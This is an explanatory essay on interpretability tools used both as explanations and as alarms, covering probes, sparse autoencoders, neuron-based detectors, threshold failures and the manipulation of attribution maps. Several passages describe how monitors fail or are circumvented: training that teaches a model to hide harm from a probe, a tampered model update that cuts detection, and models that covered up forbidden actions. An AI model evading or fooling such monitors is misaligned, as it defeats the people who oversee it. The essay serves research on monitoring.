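# Using one interpretability tool as both an explanation and an alarm

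## What makes an explanation valid and what makes an alarm valid

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research on what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model such as Claude or GPT learns its abilities from data, and nobody writes down the steps by which it turns a question into an answer. Researchers have therefore built tools that read the network's internal state. People use such a tool as an explanation when they take its output as an account of what the model represents or why it acted as it did. They use it as an alarm when it runs over many cases and flags some of them without a person reading each one.

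Large developers now do both. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wants to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and to trace it to its causes afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists classifiers that read a model's internals as the bottom layer of the company's monitoring, beneath AI reviewers and human responders. The research in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) informed Google's use of similar classifiers against misuse in the Gemini models that the public uses. A flag from such a system can trigger automated safeguards or a human review, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

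### The tools

For each word or fragment of a word it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. Later layers work from these lists, so the numbers contain what the model has extracted from the text so far. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that humans can't read activations directly, and introduces a tool that translates them into ordinary prose.

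A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, label them, record the model's activations on each, and fit weights that separate the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a fixed offset. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can find only a concept that somebody was already looking for and had defined well enough to label.

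Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be trained without labelled data. An SAE is a second model that rewrites each activation as a combination of directions called features. It is "sparse" because only a few features are active at a time. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in automatic feature labelling. The features have no names at first, so people or language models read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a label, such as "the colour green".

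An attribution map gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a loan application) a score meant to show how much that part influenced the output. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a part of the input changes slightly. Others delete or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes.

### One activation, read twice

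Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Let the activation be (2, −1), the probe's weights (1.5, 0.5) and its offset −1. The score is

1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5.

Suppose the safety team has set the probe to flag every case that scores above 0. The probe flags this case, which is all an alarm has to do, and the team doesn't need to know what the first number stands for.

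Now a reviewer asks why. The team shows the arithmetic: the first number contributed 3 and the second subtracted 0.5. The team knows from earlier examples that the first number tends to be high when a text concerns explosives, so it tells the reviewer that the model took this to be a request about explosives and answered accordingly. This explanation uses the same weights as the alarm, but it makes a claim about the model rather than the probe. The weights fully explain the probe, since a linear probe consists of nothing else, but they show only that a number correlated with explosives could be read from the model.

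Suppose the later layers ignore the first number and use only the second. Setting the first number to 0 would then lower the score to −1.5 and stop the flag, while the model's answer would stay exactly the same. The request might well have been dangerous and the flag correct, but the team would still have told the reviewer something false.

### Judging an explanation

An explanation of a model should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. How well an explanation reads is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, observe that people often use the word "explainability" for any readable justification of an output, including one that does not reflect the model's internal logic. Sharkey and colleagues collect several examples of this problem. Researchers have found plausible explanations for directions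 in activation space that they had picked arbitrarily. Annotators who studied the same directions in BERT, an older language model, interpreted them very differently depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. Some gradient-based attribution methods even return maps that do not depend on the model.

To test an explanation, researchers change the part of the activation that it names, let the model finish its computation, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which the company offers as early results, contains an example. When a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass, two features with nearly identical descriptions were active, both apparently about the colour green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature did matter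 for a different question. Asked for the code that web pages use for green, the model gave the code for blue once the researchers suppressed that feature. Both features were therefore about green, but only the first affected the answer about grass.

The usual descriptions do little to help tell such features apart. The same researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features, each with one member that changed the model's behaviour, and had a language model guess which one it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the guesses scored 0.457 when the language model saw only the passages that most activated each feature. The score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one feeds into and which words it promotes. Ten groups is a small sample, and even the better score is far from 0.

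An explanation needs more support than a successful intervention. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, separates three levels of support. A feature can be associated with the bad cases, meaning it is more active on them. The model can depend on the feature, so that changing it changes the model's predictions. The explanation is supported only if that dependence is also specific to the behaviour being explained and holds up against a fair comparison. Angdembay tested language models that read simulated workplace logs and score how unusual each worker's day looks. The explanation being tested was a set of five SAE features that were more active on days of misuse. Removing them worsened the model's predictions of behaviour on those days by 4.41 thousandths of a nat, a unit of prediction error (95% interval 1.81 to 7.28), so the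 model did depend on them. Relative to a control edit to other features, however, the removal did less damage on misuse days than on matched normal days, by 4.60 thousandths of a nat. The test therefore did not show that the dependence was specific to misuse, and an analyst should not have read the five features as the mark of an insider.

The control also needs scrutiny. It should resemble the removal as closely as possible while leaving the features in place, which requires a way to measure the distance between edits. Angdembay calculated how far that measure would have to shift for the observed effect to vanish. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, the required shift was at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures, so two careful auditors could run the same test and reach different verdicts.

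Finally, people have to be able to understand the explanation. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could understand it. One practical test is whether people given the explanation can predict where a feature will be active, or what the model will do with an input they have not seen. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly asks for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. There is no agreed overall score for validity. *DECODE* notes that faithfulness metrics can disagree about a single explanation, and Sharkey and colleagues point to work in which an account of a model's mechanism fitted its average behaviour on a task well but individual cases badly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know why the model did a particular thing.

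### Judging an alarm

Alarms are easier to score, because labelled cases supply the right answers. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the alarm flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the alarm goes off. Lowering it catches more bad cases and raises more false alarms. (How many of the flags turn out to be right depends also on how rare bad cases are.)

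Researchers often want a summary that does not depend on the threshold, and the standard one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple meaning. Take one bad case and one good case at random; AUROC is the chance that the bad one scores higher, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the bad case and S⁻ that of the good one. If two bad cases score 1.5 and 0.2, and two good ones 0.5 and −1, there are four pairs. The bad case wins three of them, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

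AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, but an alarm also has to work at a fixed threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that predict, from activations, whether an AI agent will carry out instructions planted in the tool results it reads. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had required at least 40 bad cases and labels the test as short of support, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but two more cases would probably not change the conclusion about a monitor that missed all 38.

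The mismatch has several sources. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an alarm needs a strict one, and a few high-scoring good cases can push that threshold above nearly all the bad ones. Repeated readings also make false alarms more likely. If a probe has a 5% false-positive rate per reading and takes ten independent readings during one harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Setting a strict threshold also takes data. Gao calculates that a team needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to claim with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5%. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, so the procedure set no threshold.

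An alarm must also stay valid when the model is updated, and AUROC can miss a failure here too. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed while they replaced the underlying model with an updated version. After the worst update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The toy probe shows how this can happen. If an update adds 1 to the first number of every activation, every score rises by 1.5. A harmless case that used to score −1 now scores 0.5, and the probe flags it. The order of the cases doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. Once a team knows that the threshold needs repair, the fix can be simple. In the first half of their comparisons, Shire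 and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to its target by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

Smaller changes in how a probe is run can also change its verdicts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes and ran them under different batch sizes and numerical precisions, settings that engineers change to save money. The rankings held, but the change in overall accuracy understated the number of flipped verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because flips in one direction cancelled flips in the other. Each flip can still change whether an alarm blocks someone's request. The inputs can also change, and the Gemini researchers found that existing probe designs had difficulty when they moved from short inputs to long ones.

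### Why one does not imply the other

The toy case in which the model ignored the first number was invented, but Sharkey and colleagues describe the same problem with probes in general. Researchers can train a successful probe on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses and testing these by intervention. For an alarm, responding to features that don't cause the output may even help. In the case of deception, they note that it may be hard to separate features that only recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that produce it. A detector that flags both will catch the mechanisms that produce deception, but someone who used its output as an explanation would conclude that a model was deceiving when it had only read about deceit.

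An explanation can also be valid when the alarm is not, though this failure gets less attention. Angdembay's five features passed a test of dependence, so it was true that the model used them, but this did not distinguish days of misuse from other days. In a separate exploratory analysis, on another release of the simulated logs, the five features selected there were active on 14 of 73 new misuse days, all from two workers. An alarm triggered only by those features would have missed the other 59. The updates that Shire and Kim studied show another way an alarm can fail. Its false-positive rate depends on where the threshold sits among the scores of harmless cases. An explanation that names a feature and shows its effect contains no threshold, so it can be correct while the alarm flags fifteen times too many people.

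The two standards can also favour different tools. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that call software tools, probes on raw activations predicted whether a call was needed with 81.0% accuracy on one model, against 71.4% for probes on SAE features. The researchers kept the SAE version because people could inspect it. That choice is defensible, but being able to inspect a feature isn't evidence that the model uses it.

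The two standards are related. An alarm built on a mere correlation works only as long as the correlation lasts. If the signal it tracks plays no part in producing the behaviour, something could change the signal without changing the behaviour, and the alarm could then fail. Whether this happens depends on what people or processes are acting on the model.

### Four sources of pressure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A probe's score tracks harm because the two were correlated in the data its builders collected. If something influences the score directly, the score may stop tracking harm.

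The pressure can come from someone who alters the inputs but not the network, such as a user who rewords a request or an applicant who adjusts a form. Explanations are as vulnerable to this as alarms are. Sharkey and colleagues cite a series of papers showing that an adversary can obtain any attribution map by perturbing the input or by training the model.

Someone who can alter the model has more room to mislead the tool. A lender, for example, might want its system to look fair to an auditor. Sengupta and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, while a popular attribution method pointed to a harmless one such as age. Alarms are vulnerable to the same kind of tampering. In one experiment by Shire and Kim, an attacker who controlled a model update reduced detection for one of three targeted kinds of harm in three of five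 runs, without affecting either of two routine checks.

A tool used in training can become misleading without anyone intending deception. If developers reward a model for a low score on a harm probe, training will adjust the network in whatever way lowers the score, either by making the model less harmful or by representing harm in a way the probe does not detect. The second outcome, in which the score improves but the unwanted behaviour remains, is circumvention. OpenAI's account of its monitoring has a section on watching agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade.

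The last source is people who choose among models by the tool's readings. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model without using the probe in training, then releases the version with the best probe score. Every reading contains some error, so if the ten versions are equally harmful, the best score goes to the version with the most favourable error. Choosing in this way and training on the tool are both forms of training pressure, meaning any process that favours models with better-looking readings from the tool.

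Researchers could test all of this by taking a tool that passes both standards on some model and applying one of the four pressures. They would then measure the detection rate and false-positive rate on fresh labelled cases at the old threshold, and separately intervene on whatever the explanation identifies to see whether the model still depends on it. Repeating this for each pressure would show which ones make the tool fail as an explanation, as an alarm, or as both.

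## What sharing one tool costs when nobody is trying to fool it

Even without these pressures, the two jobs can conflict, because the most accurate detector may be one that people can't understand. For a while, researchers had reason to hope that a readable detector would also be the better alarm. A probe that draws on thousands of numbers can rely on accidents of its training data, such as a quirk of punctuation in the harmful examples. Using only a few meaningful features leaves less room for such mistakes, so a readable probe might work better on new kinds of input.

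### Readable features against plain probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of that hope. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, an open model. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop a model from refusing. Some of the harmless prompts were decoys that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in an alarming sentence. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and decoys that were not in the training data.

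A plain linear probe was nearly perfect, including on the new data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About twenty features together fit them and also worked on fresh examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new data, where readable features were supposed to help. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the trouble seems to be that the SAE leaves out useful information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, that probe also did worse on the new data. They leave open why the SAE features fell short. Gemma may have a concept of harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn. Or it may have no such concept, and the linear probe on the original activations works by combining many others. In the second case, no short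 description of what the probe detects would be true, and the mixture that makes the alarm accurate would also make it hard to explain.

The SAE did help Smith and colleagues clean the data. Its features showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and the researchers removed these differences before comparing the tools. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets. The comparison therefore understates the SAE's contribution, though the researchers think they could have found the problem without it, given more time.

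In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that would favour SAEs, reasoning that readable features should help most where a concept is hard to detect. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but the researchers found no way of adding them to ordinary methods that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. Simpler tools also matched the SAE's apparent ability to expose flawed datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared each time they found a stronger method to compare against.

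Those results are more than a year old, and SAE designs have changed since, but newer work also raises doubt about using SAEs for explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known in advance, which isn't possible with a real language model. In the conference version of the study, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers have often judged SAEs by how well they reproduce activations, but these results suggest that an SAE can do this fairly well with mostly the wrong features. The percentages may not carry over to language models, whose activations may differ from the artificial data, but good reconstruction is probably still weak evidence that an SAE has found the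 true features.

### Single neurons as detectors

An SAE adds errors of its own. The network's existing neurons need no extra training, and in November 2026 a study from Anthropic tried them as both an explanation and an alarm. These neurons are in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each word or word fragment separately. A neuron computes one number, its firing strength, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activation that later layers read. People can therefore study both the texts on which a neuron fires and what it adds when it does.

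In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models using the passages that made each neuron fire most, automatically written descriptions of it, and the J-lens, a method that interprets what the neuron adds. Either an agent running on Claude or a simple similarity search picked the neurons that seemed to fit a given kind of harm, without anyone first having to label examples of harmful and harmless text.

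The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The ranking was the same in 2025, with a different readable unit. This is to be expected, because labelled examples teach a classifier where harmful text ends and harmless text begins, while a neuron is picked by its description without that training. When a new kind of misuse appears, though, a team lacks labelled examples, and a neuron lets it detect the misuse better than keyword search would on the first day. The team still needs harmless cases to set the threshold.

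Comparing each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The researchers used models that had deliberately been given a fault, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They wanted to find the neurons behind the fault and build audits that start from the weights. An auditor needs good leads but can check them one by one, so the tool can be useful even when it is too inaccurate to be a good alarm.

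A description of when a neuron fires can also differ from a description of what it contributes to the model's answer. In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that adds the name "John" on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. That kind of description suits an alarm, which only has to detect when the neuron is active, but as an explanation of the answer it would leave out the neuron's contribution.

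Descriptions of neurons can be good, however. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a Qwen model and describe them. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy test because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back the firing strengths that a model had guessed from the description. For strong firings, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

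A complete explanation would need many such descriptions. Tigges and colleagues found that they could silence the weakest 92.2% of the neuron firings they studied with only a 2.9% rise in prediction error, which suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a few strong firings. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per word or word fragment as the smallest. As models grow, a complete explanation of what they did gets longer, but an alarm can still read a single neuron.

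### When almost every flag is wrong

So far the cost of sharing has been some lost accuracy. How much that matters depends on how rare the bad cases are.

Suppose a company runs an alarm over a million transcripts, and 10 of them are bad. The alarm catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of flags that are right is

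9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

People need about 84 hours to review all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each, or more than nine hours for each bad transcript they find. Yet the detector is good by the usual standards, with an AUROC of at least about 0.9. Catching all ten bad transcripts would hardly help, because the share of correct flags would still be only about 1%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, roughly a hundredth of its current level.

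Suppose the company now attaches an explanation to every flag, stating what raised the score, for instance that the model's activations resembled those it has on requests for explosives. More than 99 in 100 of these explanations will accompany a harmless transcript. The explanation may well be true of all 1,009 flagged transcripts, since the resemblance is why the alarm flagged them, so it doesn't help the reviewer find the nine harmful ones.

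An explanation helps only if it looks very different on bad transcripts than on harmless ones. If it looks incriminating on 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, a reviewer who keeps only the incriminating cases is left with about 8 bad transcripts and 100 harmless ones, so 7.5% of the remaining flags are right. Incriminating explanations would have to be about 111 times as common on true flags as on false ones before a transcript with one was more likely bad than not. That requires information the score did not already contain, which a restatement of the probe's own arithmetic can't provide.

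An explanation can also be faithful and still mislead the reviewer. A student might ask how a famous data breach worked, and the model might represent the question as an attack. "The model took this for an attack" would then be a true statement about the model, even though the student had done nothing wrong. An engineer repairing the model wants that statement. A reviewer deciding whether to suspend the student's account needs a judgement about the transcript, and under time pressure could easily mistake the statement about the model for one. Longer explanations with more caveats would reduce the risk, but each extra minute of reading per explanation adds about 17 hours to the review.

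A company could use a different method for each job. On the same figures, the alarm has to run on a million transcripts and the explanation on only 1,009, so the company can use about a thousand times as much computation for each explanation as for each alarm reading. It could rerun the model on every flagged transcript with the suspect feature removed. It could also use a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that each of the autoencoder's two parts starts as a full copy of the model it describes, so running it on all the traffic would take a very large amount of computation.

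### What a company asks of its alarm

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google paper, describes probes that look for requests whose answers would help with cyberattacks. Having a second, comparably capable language model read every prompt might double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor.

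To set each probe's threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of its errors. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. The first weight is large because nearly all traffic is harmless, so even small error rates there produce most of the flags. Even with that weighting, the probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At that rate, a million harmless transcripts would produce 7,000 false flags and require about 580 hours of review. The 0.1% rate in the worked example matches the lowest that any of their classifiers reached on such prompts.

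Long inputs caused the most dramatic failures. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million words and word fragments, and someone may place a harmful request among thousands of lines of ordinary code. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole input missed 99.13% of these attacks, which is easy to understand: a request of 50 fragments in an input of 900,000 makes up less than 0.006% of the average. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten fragments and takes the highest. It missed 3.03%. (It also raised more false alarms on long harmless inputs than the averaging probe, 1.23% against 0.5%.)

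The repair made the probe harder to interpret. With the linear probe in the earlier example, a reviewer could see how much each number in the activation added to the score. The selected probe first passes each activation through a small neural network and then combines ten sets of learned weights, so its score can't be shown as a short sum. It can still show where in the text the score was highest, which helps a reviewer faced with a million fragments. But the reason for the flag may be earlier in the text, because the activation at one word also contains information from the words before it.

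The researchers cared a great deal about changes in the data. All their test sets differed from the data used to train the probes and set thresholds. They also looked for designs that could train on short inputs and still handle long ones, because training on long inputs cost 22 times as much. To search for better designs, they used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically generates and improves programs. One of its designs performed about as well as the researchers' best handmade ones. The search aimed to lower error rates, which doesn't favour probes that people can understand.

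A misuse filter may not need to explain the model's internals at all, so none of this means that Google neglected explanation. In the best setup the researchers tested, the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt itself. The combination had a lower error than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. On a million transcripts, 8% is 80,000, which a language model can handle but human reviewers can't. A language model can also be asked to point out what is suspicious in the prompt, which is what someone reviewing a user's request wants to know. To learn why Gemini answered the user as it did, people still need to look inside the model.

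### Should detection scores decide which tools survive?

If readable tools are usually worse at detection, a field that judges itself by detection will abandon them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar complaint about a change of direction at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced that their team would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, and would work directly on safety problems and measure its progress by results.

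The essay argues that this sets up an unfair contest, because tools that read a model's internals are laborious to build, and a practical score compares them with simpler methods that are not. Only projects that beat the simpler methods survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay warns that researchers eventually stop asking separately what they learned, because others recognise only a better score as progress. It advises committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

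The neuron study lends this some support. Judged by detection alone, neurons would have ranked behind trained classifiers, and the project might have ended there, although the same neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. The history of SAEs is less clear-cut. Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority after their probing results, but they say those results alone would not have been enough. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them.

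Those who favour practical tests have a strong reply. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check a tool's findings against one, and they can easily persuade themselves that the tool has found the true concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues say they did this repeatedly until they tried better comparisons. The SAEs that recovered under a tenth of the true features in artificial data also looked respectable by the usual measure. Smith and colleagues reason that a tool that gets close to the truth about a model should let people do something today that they couldn't do before, and that people should have less confidence in it if it doesn't.

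A practical test also doesn't have to be a detection test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as an example to follow. In that work, simple changes to Claude Sonnet's activations were more effective than complicated methods. The practical benefit came from learning something about the model, so the essay's choice between understanding and usefulness looks too stark. The intervention and prediction tests in the previous section also produce scores, and an explanation can fail them. But grading the explanation by the alarm's score would undermine the tool's use as an explanation.

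Teams may end up doing so anyway, because the alarm's score takes little work to get. Once someone has labelled a dataset, a computer can rank fifty probes on it in an afternoon. Testing explanations takes a separate intervention for each claim, and often a check of whether people understood it. A poor score today is also weak evidence about how well a tool could eventually work. Smith and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to tell an SAE's fundamental flaws from those that somebody will fix.

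Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be a full account of how networks work, but that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may catch less. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that people want explained, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Even a detector with a perfect AUROC would not be enough for those investigations, because the investigators already know that something went wrong and are trying to find out why.

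## How an explanation can be changed while the model's behaviour stays the same

An investigator can record everything a model did without learning why, because two models can give the same answer in every observed case while depending on different things.

### Two models that always agree

Suppose a hospital measures each patient's temperature with two thermometers, and the readings, x₁ and x₂, have been equal for every patient so far. One model uses only the first reading and another uses only the second:

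f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

g(x₁, x₂) = x₂

Since x₂ = x₁ throughout the data, f and g agree on every case, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a gradient-based attribution map correctly attributes f's output entirely to the first thermometer and g's entirely to the second. The difference would matter if the first thermometer broke, because f would start giving wrong answers and g would not.

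For any number a, the model ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ also gives the same answers, and its gradient is (a, 1 − a). Anyone who can choose a can therefore choose the map, and nobody who checks only the answers will notice.

A lender could use this freedom to hide discrimination. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank that scores loan applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Anyone who sees the weights can see the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which in this simplified example always equals 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add a thousand times it to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes.

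Take a woman whose income is 1 on the bank's scale, and explain her score by multiplying each input by its weight:

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.9 | 0.1 | not used | −0.8 |
| Altered | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |

Under either model she would have scored 1.8 points higher as a man, yet a reader would conclude from the second row that the bank cared about money and hardly at all about gender. The arithmetic in that row is correct, but the two large numbers nearly cancel for every possible applicant, and a chart of separate contributions doesn't make that clear.

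### Why neural networks leave so much room

Real data seldom contains such neat duplicates, but images leave even more freedom to change the explanation. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Most combinations of these numbers look like static, and realistic pictures lie on a thin surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all combinations. Training pictures all come from this surface, so training determines how a classifier's output changes along it, but not in directions that lead off it. A gradient map includes the slopes in every direction, and most directions lead off the surface.

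Anders and colleagues proved that this freedom is nearly complete. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and has a gradient map close to the target. Let the surface have d dimensions and the input D, and scale the scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The average squared difference from the target is then at most d/D. A 30-dimensional surface in a space of 3,000 dimensions gives 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1 for each input. (With the two thermometers d/D is 1/2, so the theorem promises little.)

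The proof assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface, which is probably only roughly true of real pictures, so the researchers also tested the claim in practice. They trained networks on three sets of small images to keep an existing classifier's answers while producing maps in the shape of the number 42. The maps scored about 0.8 against the target on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

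Someone who can't replace the model may still be able to change its explanation by altering the input. This wouldn't work on f or g, because a linear model has the same gradient at every input, but neural networks have kinks where the gradient changes abruptly. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two numbers. At (1.01, 1.00), its output is 1.01 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01), the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 reverses the map without changing the output.

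Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, worked out how far such a change can go. All the inputs to which a network gives one particular output form a surface of their own, and the gradient points straight out of it. Where this surface curves sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way. For networks without kinks, they derived the limit

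‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q),

where p and q are nearby inputs with the same output, h is the gradient map scaled to length 1, d is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and λ is the greatest curvature in the area. On a curved surface that path can be much longer than the straight line, which is why two pictures that look identical can have very different maps. The formula also suggests a defence, since a flatter network leaves less room for manipulation.

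### Altered pictures

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and made small changes intended to shift the attribution map without changing the label. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the maps from three attribution methods shifted to parts of the picture that people would not consider relevant. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it.

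Some of this instability occurs without an attacker. When the researchers randomly shifted every pixel by 8 units (image files usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255), fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The random changes mostly preserved the overall shape of the maps, whereas the deliberate ones moved it.

Explanations other than maps were vulnerable too. Influence functions explain an answer by listing the training examples that most affected it. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five after the change. The network classified one altered sunflower even more confidently as a sunflower, but the training pictures listed as most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

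Ghorbani and colleagues insist that none of this shows the explanation methods to be broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in a particular picture, and that sensitivity really did change. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads the map as the reason for a diagnosis, because nothing relevant about the patient has changed.

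Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could choose the false map in advance. They tested six explanation methods on 100 pictures each. They could give a picture of a dog a cat picture's map, and they made another picture's map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". The classification stayed the same in every example.

### Altered networks

All of these changes work on one picture at a time. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the network instead, so that the maps became false even for unaltered pictures. They gave three well-known image classifiers further training that favoured false maps as well as correct answers. In some of the resulting networks, the maps highlighted the frame of the picture, wherever the object was. They tested three kinds of false map and two targeted explanation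 methods on 10,000 pictures not used in training. By their own threshold, more than half of the maps were false in 17 of the 18 combinations of classifier, kind of false map and explanation method.

The altered networks' behaviour did change slightly. Their accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on average, and by 3.1 at worst. Someone with the original network could notice a drop from 76.1% to 73.0%, but to anyone else 73.0% would look like an ordinary score.

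A harder goal was to swap the explanations of two objects in one picture, so that the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine. This worked for about 95% of test pictures on one network and almost none on another. Anders and colleagues proved that the freedom to change explanations exists, but these results show that it is not always easy to exploit.

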